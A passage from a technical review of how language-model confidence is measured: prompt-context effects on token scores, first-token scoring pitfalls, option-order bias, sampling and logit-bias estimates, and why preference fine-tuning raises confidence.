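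The role attached to an answer had a larger effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a possible answer, either as its own earlier reply or inside the user's message, and asked whether it was correct. With P(True), the models' confidence was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared as their own, and ECE was 0.098 higher. Users of a closed chat API can often run the same comparison, because they write the list of messages.

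The space before the letter can affect accuracy as well as calibration. In *Mind the Gap*, tokenizing the space together with the letter raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 points on HellaSwag. It also changed which model ranked first on MMLU.

### The same answers after different prompts

Changing a prompt usually changes the model's answers as well as its confidence, so the effect on confidence is hard to isolate. For example, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports 65.4% accuracy on out-of-domain questions with the ordinary answer format and 60.4% when the format also asked the model to rate its answer.

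Kim and Kang avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They asked five open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a short answer and the probability that it was correct. They graded each answer, then placed it after three different texts and read the probabilities of its tokens each time. The token score is the length-corrected score described earlier. These are the averages over 20 settings, each a combination of one model and one dataset:

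| Scoring context | User's message | Start of the reply | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Question, then "Answer:" | The answer itself | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| "Answer:" slot | Question | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| "Guess:" slot | Request for a guess and its probability | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The models originally wrote their answers in the "Guess:" slot. Scoring the same answers in that slot instead of in the bare context raised the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732. The token score's AUROC also rose in all 20 settings, so the context changed how the answers ranked as well as the size of their scores. Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, which was higher than the token score's AUROC in the bare context but lower than its AUROC in the "Guess:" slot.

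The average ECE barely changed, but ECE changed a lot in individual settings. The average token score was below accuracy in 18 settings with the bare context, but above accuracy in all 20 with the "Guess:" slot. Whether the higher score improves calibration depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right 60% of the time, an average score of 0.149 is 45 points too low and one of 0.732 is only 13 points too high. If it is right 40% of the time, 0.149 is 25 points too low and 0.732 is 33 points too high.

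The comparison with verbalized confidence also depends on the context. In the bare context, the ECEs of the two measures differed by an average of 0.304 in absolute value. Moving to the "Guess:" slot changed that gap by 0.287 on average. It reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings, and the bootstrap intervals supported all eight reversals.

Part of the rise in the token score comes from using answers the models had chosen in the "Guess:" slot. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. The two sets had almost the same average score in the bare context, but in the "Guess:" slot, the answers the models had written there scored 0.187 higher than the second set. When Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with the second set, the gap in ECE still changed by 0.181.

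### Why the instruction matters most

Kim and Kang then changed one part of the prompt at a time, combining four user messages with two openings for the reply:

| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
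| Full request without its mention of probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full request for a guess and its probability | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Asking for a short answer improved ranking the most, raising AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the reply began with "Answer:". This is probably because a chat model otherwise tends to open with a full sentence, so even a correct short answer has a low probability. Also asking for a probability left AUROC about the same when the reply began with "Guess:" and lowered it slightly when it began with "Answer:".

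Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply changed the ECE gap by only 0.031 on average, compared with 0.175 for the request for a short answer. Each part's contribution depends on the order in which the parts are changed, so these figures aren't fixed shares of the total effect.

The effect was as large or larger in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options, where all the prompts already asked for a letter. In the 10 multiple-choice settings, changing the context moved the ECE gap by 0.071 on average, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, and never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. But for Qwen3.5-9B on school science questions, the ECE gap moved by 0.343, so the multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee a stable result.

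Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, and a chat API that returns logprobs only for output tokens can't score a fixed answer in another context. People with only API access can still compare prompts, as long as they grade the answers from each prompt separately. Kim and Kang recommend computing the score with the prompt that produced the answer if the score will help decide whether to show that answer to users.

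Even small changes to a multiple-choice prompt can affect a model's accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used four versions of a prompt for classifying film reviews, and Mistral-7B's accuracy varied by 50 percentage points between them. Accuracy for the smaller Phi-4-mini varied by 8 points. Some of the variation may come from replies in the wrong format rather than worse judgements about the reviews.

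### When the reply doesn't start with the answer

Reading the first token works only if the model starts with its answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first position with the answer in the full reply. They tested six open chat models and told them to give only a single letter. On MMLU, the two answers differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B and 9.0% with Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by the first token and 41.0% when scored by the full reply.

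Some of those differences came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but the first-token method still assigned an answer to each one. On a separate set of opinion questions, telling the models to start their answers with a letter reduced the disagreement for most models but didn't remove it.

The problem persisted in newer models. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid option letter. The figure was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B but 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4. Even a valid letter can be misleading, since a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" would be scored as A. When a model reasons before answering, scoring only the first character can lower its apparent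 accuracy by 72 to 88%.

An instruction inside quoted text can also change the score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave models prompts that quoted a multiple-choice question ending with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Each prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and permitted only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as the answer. For 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an option letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first.

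P(True) prompts have the same risk because they also quote a question. In one software library's P(True) prompt, deleting the quoted instruction to answer with a letter almost eliminated the problem on MMLU for three Qwen3 models.

### How to find the fault

The clearest warning sign is a low total probability for the valid options. In the forecasting example, the first tokens of the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. Normalising hides this, so researchers have to check the total before they normalise. Guo, Zhang and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a sign that the researcher is reading the wrong position. This check doesn't need an answer key. With a closed API, the valid options may be missing from the returned list of tokens.

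A second check compares the most probable option with the answer the model writes. *TCMQA* (2026) takes both from the same reply, which is limited to 16 tokens. A study that normally requests one token can raise the limit for a sample of questions and run the same check. The temperature should be 0, because otherwise random sampling causes some disagreement too.

Tokenization can make the highest-scoring option differ from the written answer even when the reply has the right format. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), a medical image model wrote its answers inside tags. The scoring code looked for an option letter as a separate token after a closing angle bracket, but the model wrote the bracket and letter as a single token, such as ">A". The highest-scoring option differed from the written answer on 60.4% of 1,500 questions.

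Neither check shows whether a score is useful, which requires testing it on answers already marked right or wrong. In the P(True) tests, the words "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but their relative probability still ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. In the other experiment, the normalised forecasts were no better than chance.

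*MORABLES* (2025) reports that, for GPT-4o, the answer labels were consistently among the top 20 tokens. A label can be in the top 20 and still have a very small probability, so the labels' total probability is still worth checking.

### How to repair it

A stricter instruction is the simplest fix, but it doesn't always help. When Cappelletti and colleagues added a request to answer only with one of the options, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 70.2%, while Mistral-Nemo-12B's fell from 65.1% to 58.1%.

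Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it, was more reliable. The researchers began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable next token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Phi-4's share rose only to 41.2%. For the four models whose calibration the researchers tabulated, ECE with adaptive bins fell on all four datasets. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

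Many closed chat APIs don't allow prefilling. The caller can instead ask the model to write a fixed opening, as Bentegeac and colleagues did, and read the letter after it. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reads 1-to-5 ratings this way from several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its code first looks for "Score:" and takes the next valid digit, which worked for at least 95% of Gemini's outputs. If that fails, it looks for a digit near the word "score" or "rating". If that also fails, it takes the last valid digit in the reply. For calibration, recording the score as missing is safer than using that last digit.

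The opening can also vary between replies. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) shows two replies to the same request to rate a piece of research. The model gave a rating of 3 a probability of 90% in the reply that began with bold formatting and 82% in the one that didn't. The formatting may not have caused the difference, because the probabilities sometimes differed even between identical replies. If a study keeps only replies that match the requested opening, every score at least has the same visible context, but the study then has to report how many replies it excluded.

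Structured output can force the model to write a letter, but it may change the probabilities. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* took its probabilities from a separate, unconstrained pass because the format restriction removed disallowed tokens and renormalised the rest. If an API returns probabilities from after this step, the options will always total 1, so the first warning sign, a total below 1, cannot appear.

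### Preferences for letters and positions

A model may favour the letter A or the first option in the list, whatever that option says. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer on MMLU to each of the four positions and measured the accuracy each time. These are the differences between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, when the models answered without reasoning:

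| Model | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected. GPT-5.2 was clearly less affected than Qwen3-1.7B, but DeepSeek-V4 had a larger difference than Qwen3-8B in both columns, so a model's size is not a good reason to skip this check. Results in English may not carry over to other languages. With a prompt to think step by step, the difference for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

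Worked examples can create a preference for a particular answer letter. In *My Answer is C*, when the prompt included an example ending with "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no example and only an instruction to start with a letter. Varying the correct letters across the examples reduces this risk.

Moving an answer from A to D changes both its letter and its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the answer can't by itself show which of the two affects the model's choice. A researcher can separate them by changing only the letters and leaving the options in place. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that preferences for particular letters were the main cause of changes in models' choices,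 while preferences for positions were less regular and depended on the model and task.

### Averaging over reordered options

Reordering the options and averaging the results reduces both kinds of preference. With four options, four requests are enough to give every option each letter once. The researcher moves the first option to the end of the list each time, normalises the probabilities in each response, and averages them by option text rather than by letter.

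Suppose a model would give four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 if it had no preference among letters, but it doubles the weight of whichever option is labelled A:

| Option labelled A | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Option 2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Option 3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Option 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
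| Average | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model chooses Option 2 when it is labelled A and Option 1 in the other three orders. The averaged probabilities are close to the original ones. Averaging the logprobs instead, then exponentiating and renormalising, would recover the original probabilities exactly in this example. But an option missing from a top-20 list has no logprob, so averaging probabilities is usually safer with a closed API.

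*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) also adds up the scores for different spellings of each label, then averages over rotated options. Four rotations cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses all the orders and saves computation by reusing the work done on the shared question. Callers of a closed API generally have to send a separate request for each order.

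*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduces PriDe, a method that takes less computation. It estimates the model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the scores. PriDe doesn't need labelled answers, but it can't correct a preference that changes from question to question. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model can give each letter the same average probability over all orders and still change its answer to a particular question when the options are reordered.

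Averaged confidence describes a system that sends several requests and combines the results. A user who asks the question once gets a less stable answer, and its confidence may be less well calibrated. A study of ordinary use should therefore report the single-request result first, using questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the answer letters, and then the averaged result.

### What to record

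Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 published studies that compare token-based or sampling-based confidence with verbalized confidence. Four of the methods lacked a full description of the context in which the researchers obtained the score. Their reporting list asks for:

- the prompt and generation settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token score and the mark refer to the model's own answer
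- the full text before the scored answer, including the chat template, and the place where the answer starts
- the method for combining the probabilities of several tokens
- the grading rule and answer format
- the ECE estimator and its bins, together with a ranking measure such as AUROC
- paired intervals for the difference between two confidence measures
- the source and exact wording of any answer that the researcher supplied for the model to rate.

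A multiple-choice study also needs to record the order of the options, the typical total probability of the valid letters, and how often the most probable letter differs from the written answer.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example of prompt reporting. It gives the exact user message and explains how the code adds each option's letter, colon, space and text. It also reports that each model's official chat template was used, with the default text from a fixed version of its tokenizer.

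Researchers can't publish a closed model's template, but they can save each request exactly as they sent it, including line breaks and trailing spaces. If the API reports the number of prompt tokens, they can save that too. If an identical request later has a different count, the hidden text, the tokenizer or the way the provider counts tokens has changed. An unchanged count doesn't rule out a change, since the provider could have replaced some of the hidden text with other text that has the same number of tokens.

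## Estimating option probabilities when the API gives none

When an API returns no logprobs, users can still estimate option probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the API accepts the `logit_bias` parameter, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit, they can also use the replies to test whether an option's probability is above or below a threshold.

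### Counting repeated replies

The researcher sends the same question $n$ times, with temperature and `top_p` both at 1, and records the share of replies that choose each option. This share estimates the raw score when it is taken over all replies, and the option-normalised confidence when it is taken over only the replies that choose a valid option.

If an option's true probability is $p$, the standard error of its share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a probability of 0.90 and 20 replies, that is 0.067. Rare options may not appear at all:

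| Replies | Standard error at 0.90 | Chance that an option at 0.02 never appears | Chance that an option at 0.90 gets every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.067 | 67% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.042 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 13% | 0.003% |

An option that never appears in 20 sampled replies could still have a probability as high as 0.14 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). A list of top tokens usually gives a much tighter upper limit. Sampled frequencies are also a poor basis for log loss, which is infinite whenever the correct option never appears in the sample.

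The noise matters most in the bins near certainty. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 0.90 confidence in its answer to each of 1,000 questions. With 20 replies per question, about 122 questions get the same answer every time, which gives an estimated confidence of 1.00. The model is right on only 90% of these, so it looks overconfident in the top bin. If each possible share of replies has its own bin, the expected ECE is at least 0.051, although the true error is zero. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, but 100 replies per question would reduce it to about 0.024. Average confidence is much easier to estimate, because the errors on different questions cancel. Its standard error in this example is 0.002, so 20 replies per question are enough to detect overall overconfidence.

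Using the same replies to choose an answer and to estimate its probability adds another bias. If two options each have a probability of 0.50 and the researcher collects four replies, the more common answer has an average share of 0.69. The researcher can avoid this bias by taking the answer from one reply and computing its share from the others.

### Confidence after a reasoning text

Sampling has a second use with models that reason before answering, even if the API does return logprobs. The probability of the final letter then depends on the question $x$ and on the particular reasoning text $r$ that the model has just written. That text has usually settled the answer, so the letter's probability is often close to 1. The probability of option $o$ before any reasoning is an average over all the texts the model might write:

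$$p(o \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B 70% of the time and to C 30% of the time, and the model always gives the letter its reasoning led to a probability of 0.99. Every reply then looks almost certain, although the model answers B only about 70% of the time. Sampling whole replies, each with new reasoning, estimates the 70%, whereas sampling only the final letter after one saved reasoning text would estimate the 0.99.

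*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given its reasoning. Confidence in an answer given its reasoning could be well calibrated if it fell whenever the reasoning contained a mistake. But the probability of the answer letter may show only that the letter follows from the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning changes the letter's probability. They gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, asking once for the letter alone and once for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong. These are the ECEs:

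| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same answer both times, direct | Same answer both times, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
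| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns are the cleaner comparison because they cover only questions on which a model gave the same answer both times, so its accuracy is identical and only its confidence differs. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, but only slightly for the two closed ones. Over all questions, ECE fell for the GPT-4o models, whose accuracy also improved with reasoning.

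The probability after reasoning still contains some information. Fu and colleagues examined one wrong answer whose letter had a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. In another example, flawed reasoning that did not support the answer still raised its probability by about 10 points.

Other tasks show a similar narrowing. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when models grade text, their score distributions often become sharper after reasoning. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores based on token logprobs stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and became more overconfident at later reasoning steps.

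Not every reasoning model behaves this way. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the normalised probability of the answer letter in up to 20 open-weight models. After reasoning, gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely and were calibrated about as well as the related base models, or better. Their reasoning texts were longer and discussed several options. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it without access to the training details.

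### Whether sampled confidence is better calibrated

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues generated 10 long replies to each prompt and used the share that agreed on an answer as the confidence. This was the best calibrated of the four methods they tested on those replies. P(True) was usually close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. They didn't test letter probabilities in this experiment. For multiple-choice questions, they also asked the model about each option separately, while in the letter experiment the model had to choose one. Together, the results support sampling, but they don't compare it with letter probabilities on the same replies.

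Sampling can fail when a model repeats the same mistake. If all 20 replies rest on one false belief, the estimated confidence is 1.00 even though the answer is wrong. Müller and colleagues also warn about ambiguous questions and about errors in deciding which replies give the same answer, though lettered options largely prevent these errors.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports a less favourable result for sampling after reasoning. The researchers drew 50 replies to each open-ended question, graded the most common answer and used its share of the replies as the confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on harder problems.

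The underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be much more reliable than a single reply. If 60% of replies to each question are right and the rest are scattered over different wrong answers, the most common answer is almost always right, but its share is only 0.60. That share correctly predicts how often one new reply will be right, but it is far too low as a confidence in the most common answer.

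The paper proposes that next-token training should produce calibrated answers when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A model that has to work through a problem often can't do this. Among the Qwen2.5 base models tested, those that could more easily learn to predict their own answer distribution were better calibrated.

Sampling many replies from a reasoning model is expensive. On GPQA, replies from the reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' benchmark averaged 4,194 tokens. At that length, 10 replies for each of four options take about 170,000 output tokens per question. Callers can't set the temperature of GPT-6 models with reasoning on, so sampled shares reflect those models' behavior at the provider's default setting.

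### Testing a threshold with logit bias

`logit_bias` can provide information about a probability from a single reply. Suppose the options are A and B and the temperature is 0, so the software always picks the token with the highest logit. If the caller adds $b$ to B's logit, the reply is A only if A's original logit was at least $b$ higher than B's (ignoring exact ties). A's share of the two options' probability must then be at least

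$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}.$$

| Bias added to B | The reply is A only if A's share is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 |

If A's share is 0.93, the model writes A when the bias toward B is 2.20 and writes B when it is 2.94. The caller learns that the share is between 0.90 and 0.95, and more requests can narrow the range. The test uses the written reply, so it works even if the API computes logprobs before applying the bias.

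With four options, the same test would only compare the leading option with the runner-up, so a lead of 2.20 wouldn't give the leading option's share of the probability across all four.

### One request per question

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without finding the probability for any single question. The method sends one request per question, at one threshold. The model judges whether a statement is true, and the hidden score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

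Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements and five bins of equal width. The researcher splits the statements at random into five groups of 200 and tests each group at the lower edge of a different bin. Of the 200 statements tested at 0.8, 100 pass, and 70 of those are true. The top bin has a midpoint of 0.9, so about 90 of the 100 should be true if the model is calibrated. The shortfall of 20 out of 200 contributes −0.10, where the minus sign means the probabilities were too high.

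For the next bin, from 0.6 to 0.8, the method compares two groups, because no single test can show that a statement falls inside the bin. Suppose 130 of the 200 statements tested at 0.6 pass, and 88 of those are true. Subtracting the corresponding counts for the group tested at 0.8 leaves about 30 statements in the bin, 18 of them true. At the midpoint of 0.7, 21 true statements would be expected, so this bin contributes −3/200, or −0.015.

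In symbols, let $I_m$ be the group of $n_m$ statements tested at threshold $t_m$, and $a_m$ the midpoint of the bin from $t_{m-1}$ to $t_m$. For each statement, $y_i$ is 1 if it is true and $Q_i$ is 1 if it passes its test. The contribution of each bin and the estimated calibration error are

$$\hat{\Delta}_m = \frac{1}{n_{m-1}}\sum_{i \in I_{m-1}} (y_i - a_m)\,Q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in I_m} (y_i - a_m)\,Q_i, \qquad \widehat{\text{CE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} |\hat{\Delta}_m|.$$

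For the top bin, the second term is zero because no score exceeds 1. The result can differ from the ECE of the chosen option because the bins cover the whole range of the probability of "True", from 0 to 1.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, which let them compare the estimates with an ECE computed from the full probabilities. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading test, and turned the MMLU questions into 56,168 true-or-false statements. The last four columns show the typical error (root mean squared) of each estimate of the ECE:

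| Model and dataset | ECE from full probabilities | One threshold test | 1 sampled reply | 4 sampled replies | 8 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.305 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
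| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.371 | 0.073 | 0.014 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.274 | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

One threshold test per question was more accurate than one sampled reply in seven of the eight cases, and more accurate than eight sampled replies in four of them. Sampling did well with Qwen because Qwen's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, so even one reply came close to the hidden score. Searching for each probability with repeated threshold tests took about four or five requests per question to match the single-test method.

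These datasets are large, and the errors would be bigger in a small study. According to the paper's upper bounds, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many questions with threshold tests and eight times as many with full probabilities. In simulations with a calibrated model, the error from threshold tests fell at close to the predicted rate as questions were added.

#### Brier score and temperature scaling

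Threshold tests can also estimate the Brier score without bias. The researcher draws a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 for each statement. A true statement that fails its test scores $2(1-t)$, a false one that passes scores $2t$, and all others score 0. The average score is the estimate. With 1,000 statements, using threshold tests instead of the probabilities themselves raises the standard error by at most 0.018.

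Log loss is harder to estimate because a few confident mistakes can make the result very noisy. Plaud and colleagues reduce this noise by choosing more thresholds near 0 and 1. They also fit a temperature from one test per question, which on average achieved over 98% of the improvement from fitting it with full probabilities.

#### Where the method works

Many current models don't accept `logit_bias`, so researchers need to check that theirs does before starting a study. Plaud and colleagues emulated a restricted API instead of testing a closed model. To make the models write only A or B, they added 50 to both letters' logits. In 4,000 trial requests, every reply was one of the two letters and matched the answer computed from the logits. For the main experiments, they simulated the responses using saved probabilities.

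The result still depends on which letter means "True". Swapping the letters changed the probability of the same judgement by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 4 for Gemma. Plaud and colleagues therefore assigned the letters at random for each question, which spreads the bias toward one letter across both answers but does not remove it from individual scores.

The method covers only two-way choices, so a four-option question has to be rewritten as four true-or-false statements. It is also unsuitable for measuring confidence after visible reasoning, because a bias applies at every output position. Adding 50 to both letters would make the model write a letter immediately instead of reasoning first.

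## Calibration before and after preference fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that preference fine-tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They show GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows next-token training. The ECE is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, which was trained with PPO.

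### What the GPT-4 plots measure

The plots include every answer option, not only the one the model chose. ECE computed only on the chosen options could be about twice as large, so the results are hard to compare with those of most later studies. The caption doesn't give the prompt or the number of questions.

The plots also can't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, but its safety work also used extra supervised examples and a reward from GPT-4 classifiers that graded replies against written rules.

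Some of the increase in calibration error could come from lower accuracy. If a base model is right 88% of the time with an average confidence of 0.88, and fine-tuning lowers its accuracy to 84% without changing its confidence, its ECE rises to at least 0.04. OpenAI found that the base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But Nori and colleagues found the base model 3 to 5% more accurate than the released version on medical questions. On one part of a US medical licensing practice exam, with no worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 90.6% and the released version 84.8%.

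Outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the details of the training, and it didn't offer the base model to ordinary API customers. Nori and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, reported the base model's accuracy but not its calibration.

### One temperature for three tests

Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2022, in a short experiment at Anthropic. On three sets of questions, models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three sets.

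The experiment used the same temperature on every set. A single temperature could not have corrected all the probabilities if fine-tuning had distorted them differently on each set, so the result suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the base model's existing preferences. Kadavath and colleagues cite further evidence for this from a test of gender bias, on which RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

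They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't undo. Their evidence is a set of plots without ECE values, so it doesn't show how much calibration error remained.

### Why maximising reward raises confidence

Next-token training and reward maximisation favour different probabilities. Suppose a model meets many two-option questions that look alike to it. Option A is right in 70% of them and option B in 30%, and the model can't tell which are which. It gives A the same probability every time, and software samples the answer. The table shows the average log loss and the share of right answers:

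| Probability of A | Average log loss | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 69.6% |

Log loss is lowest when the probability of A is 0.70, the calibrated value, but the share of right answers keeps rising as that probability approaches 1. Training that gives one point for each right answer therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even though it has learned nothing new about the questions.

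*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers a theory of why base models would be calibrated before preference fine-tuning. If a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, lowering its confidence on that group would reduce its loss. Next-token training should find such a simple improvement. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. It assumes that base models reach this state, and supports the assumption with experiments and a partial theoretical argument.

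#### The effect of the penalty

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(o)$ be the starting probability of option $o$, $\pi(o)$ its probability after training, and $r(o)$ its average reward. Training maximises

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o) \;-\; \beta \sum_o \pi(o) \ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best $\pi$, define

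$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} \pi_0(o')\,e^{r(o')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(o) = \beta \ln \pi^*(o) - \beta \ln \pi_0(o) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_o \pi(o) \ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi^*(o)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises.

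In the example, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. The odds of A over B start at 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.4/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 0.99 |

A is still right 70% of the time in every row. With a weak penalty, a model that was calibrated before fine-tuning ends up with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 70%.

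DPO aims at the same solution, because its loss comes from rearranging this formula. The formula describes the result of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. Developers also mostly reward whole replies rather than single letters, so the effect on a letter's probability depends on how the training generalises.

### When a temperature can undo the change

Temperature scaling raises every probability to the same power and renormalises. Reward maximisation has exactly this effect when differences in reward are proportional to differences in starting log-probability.

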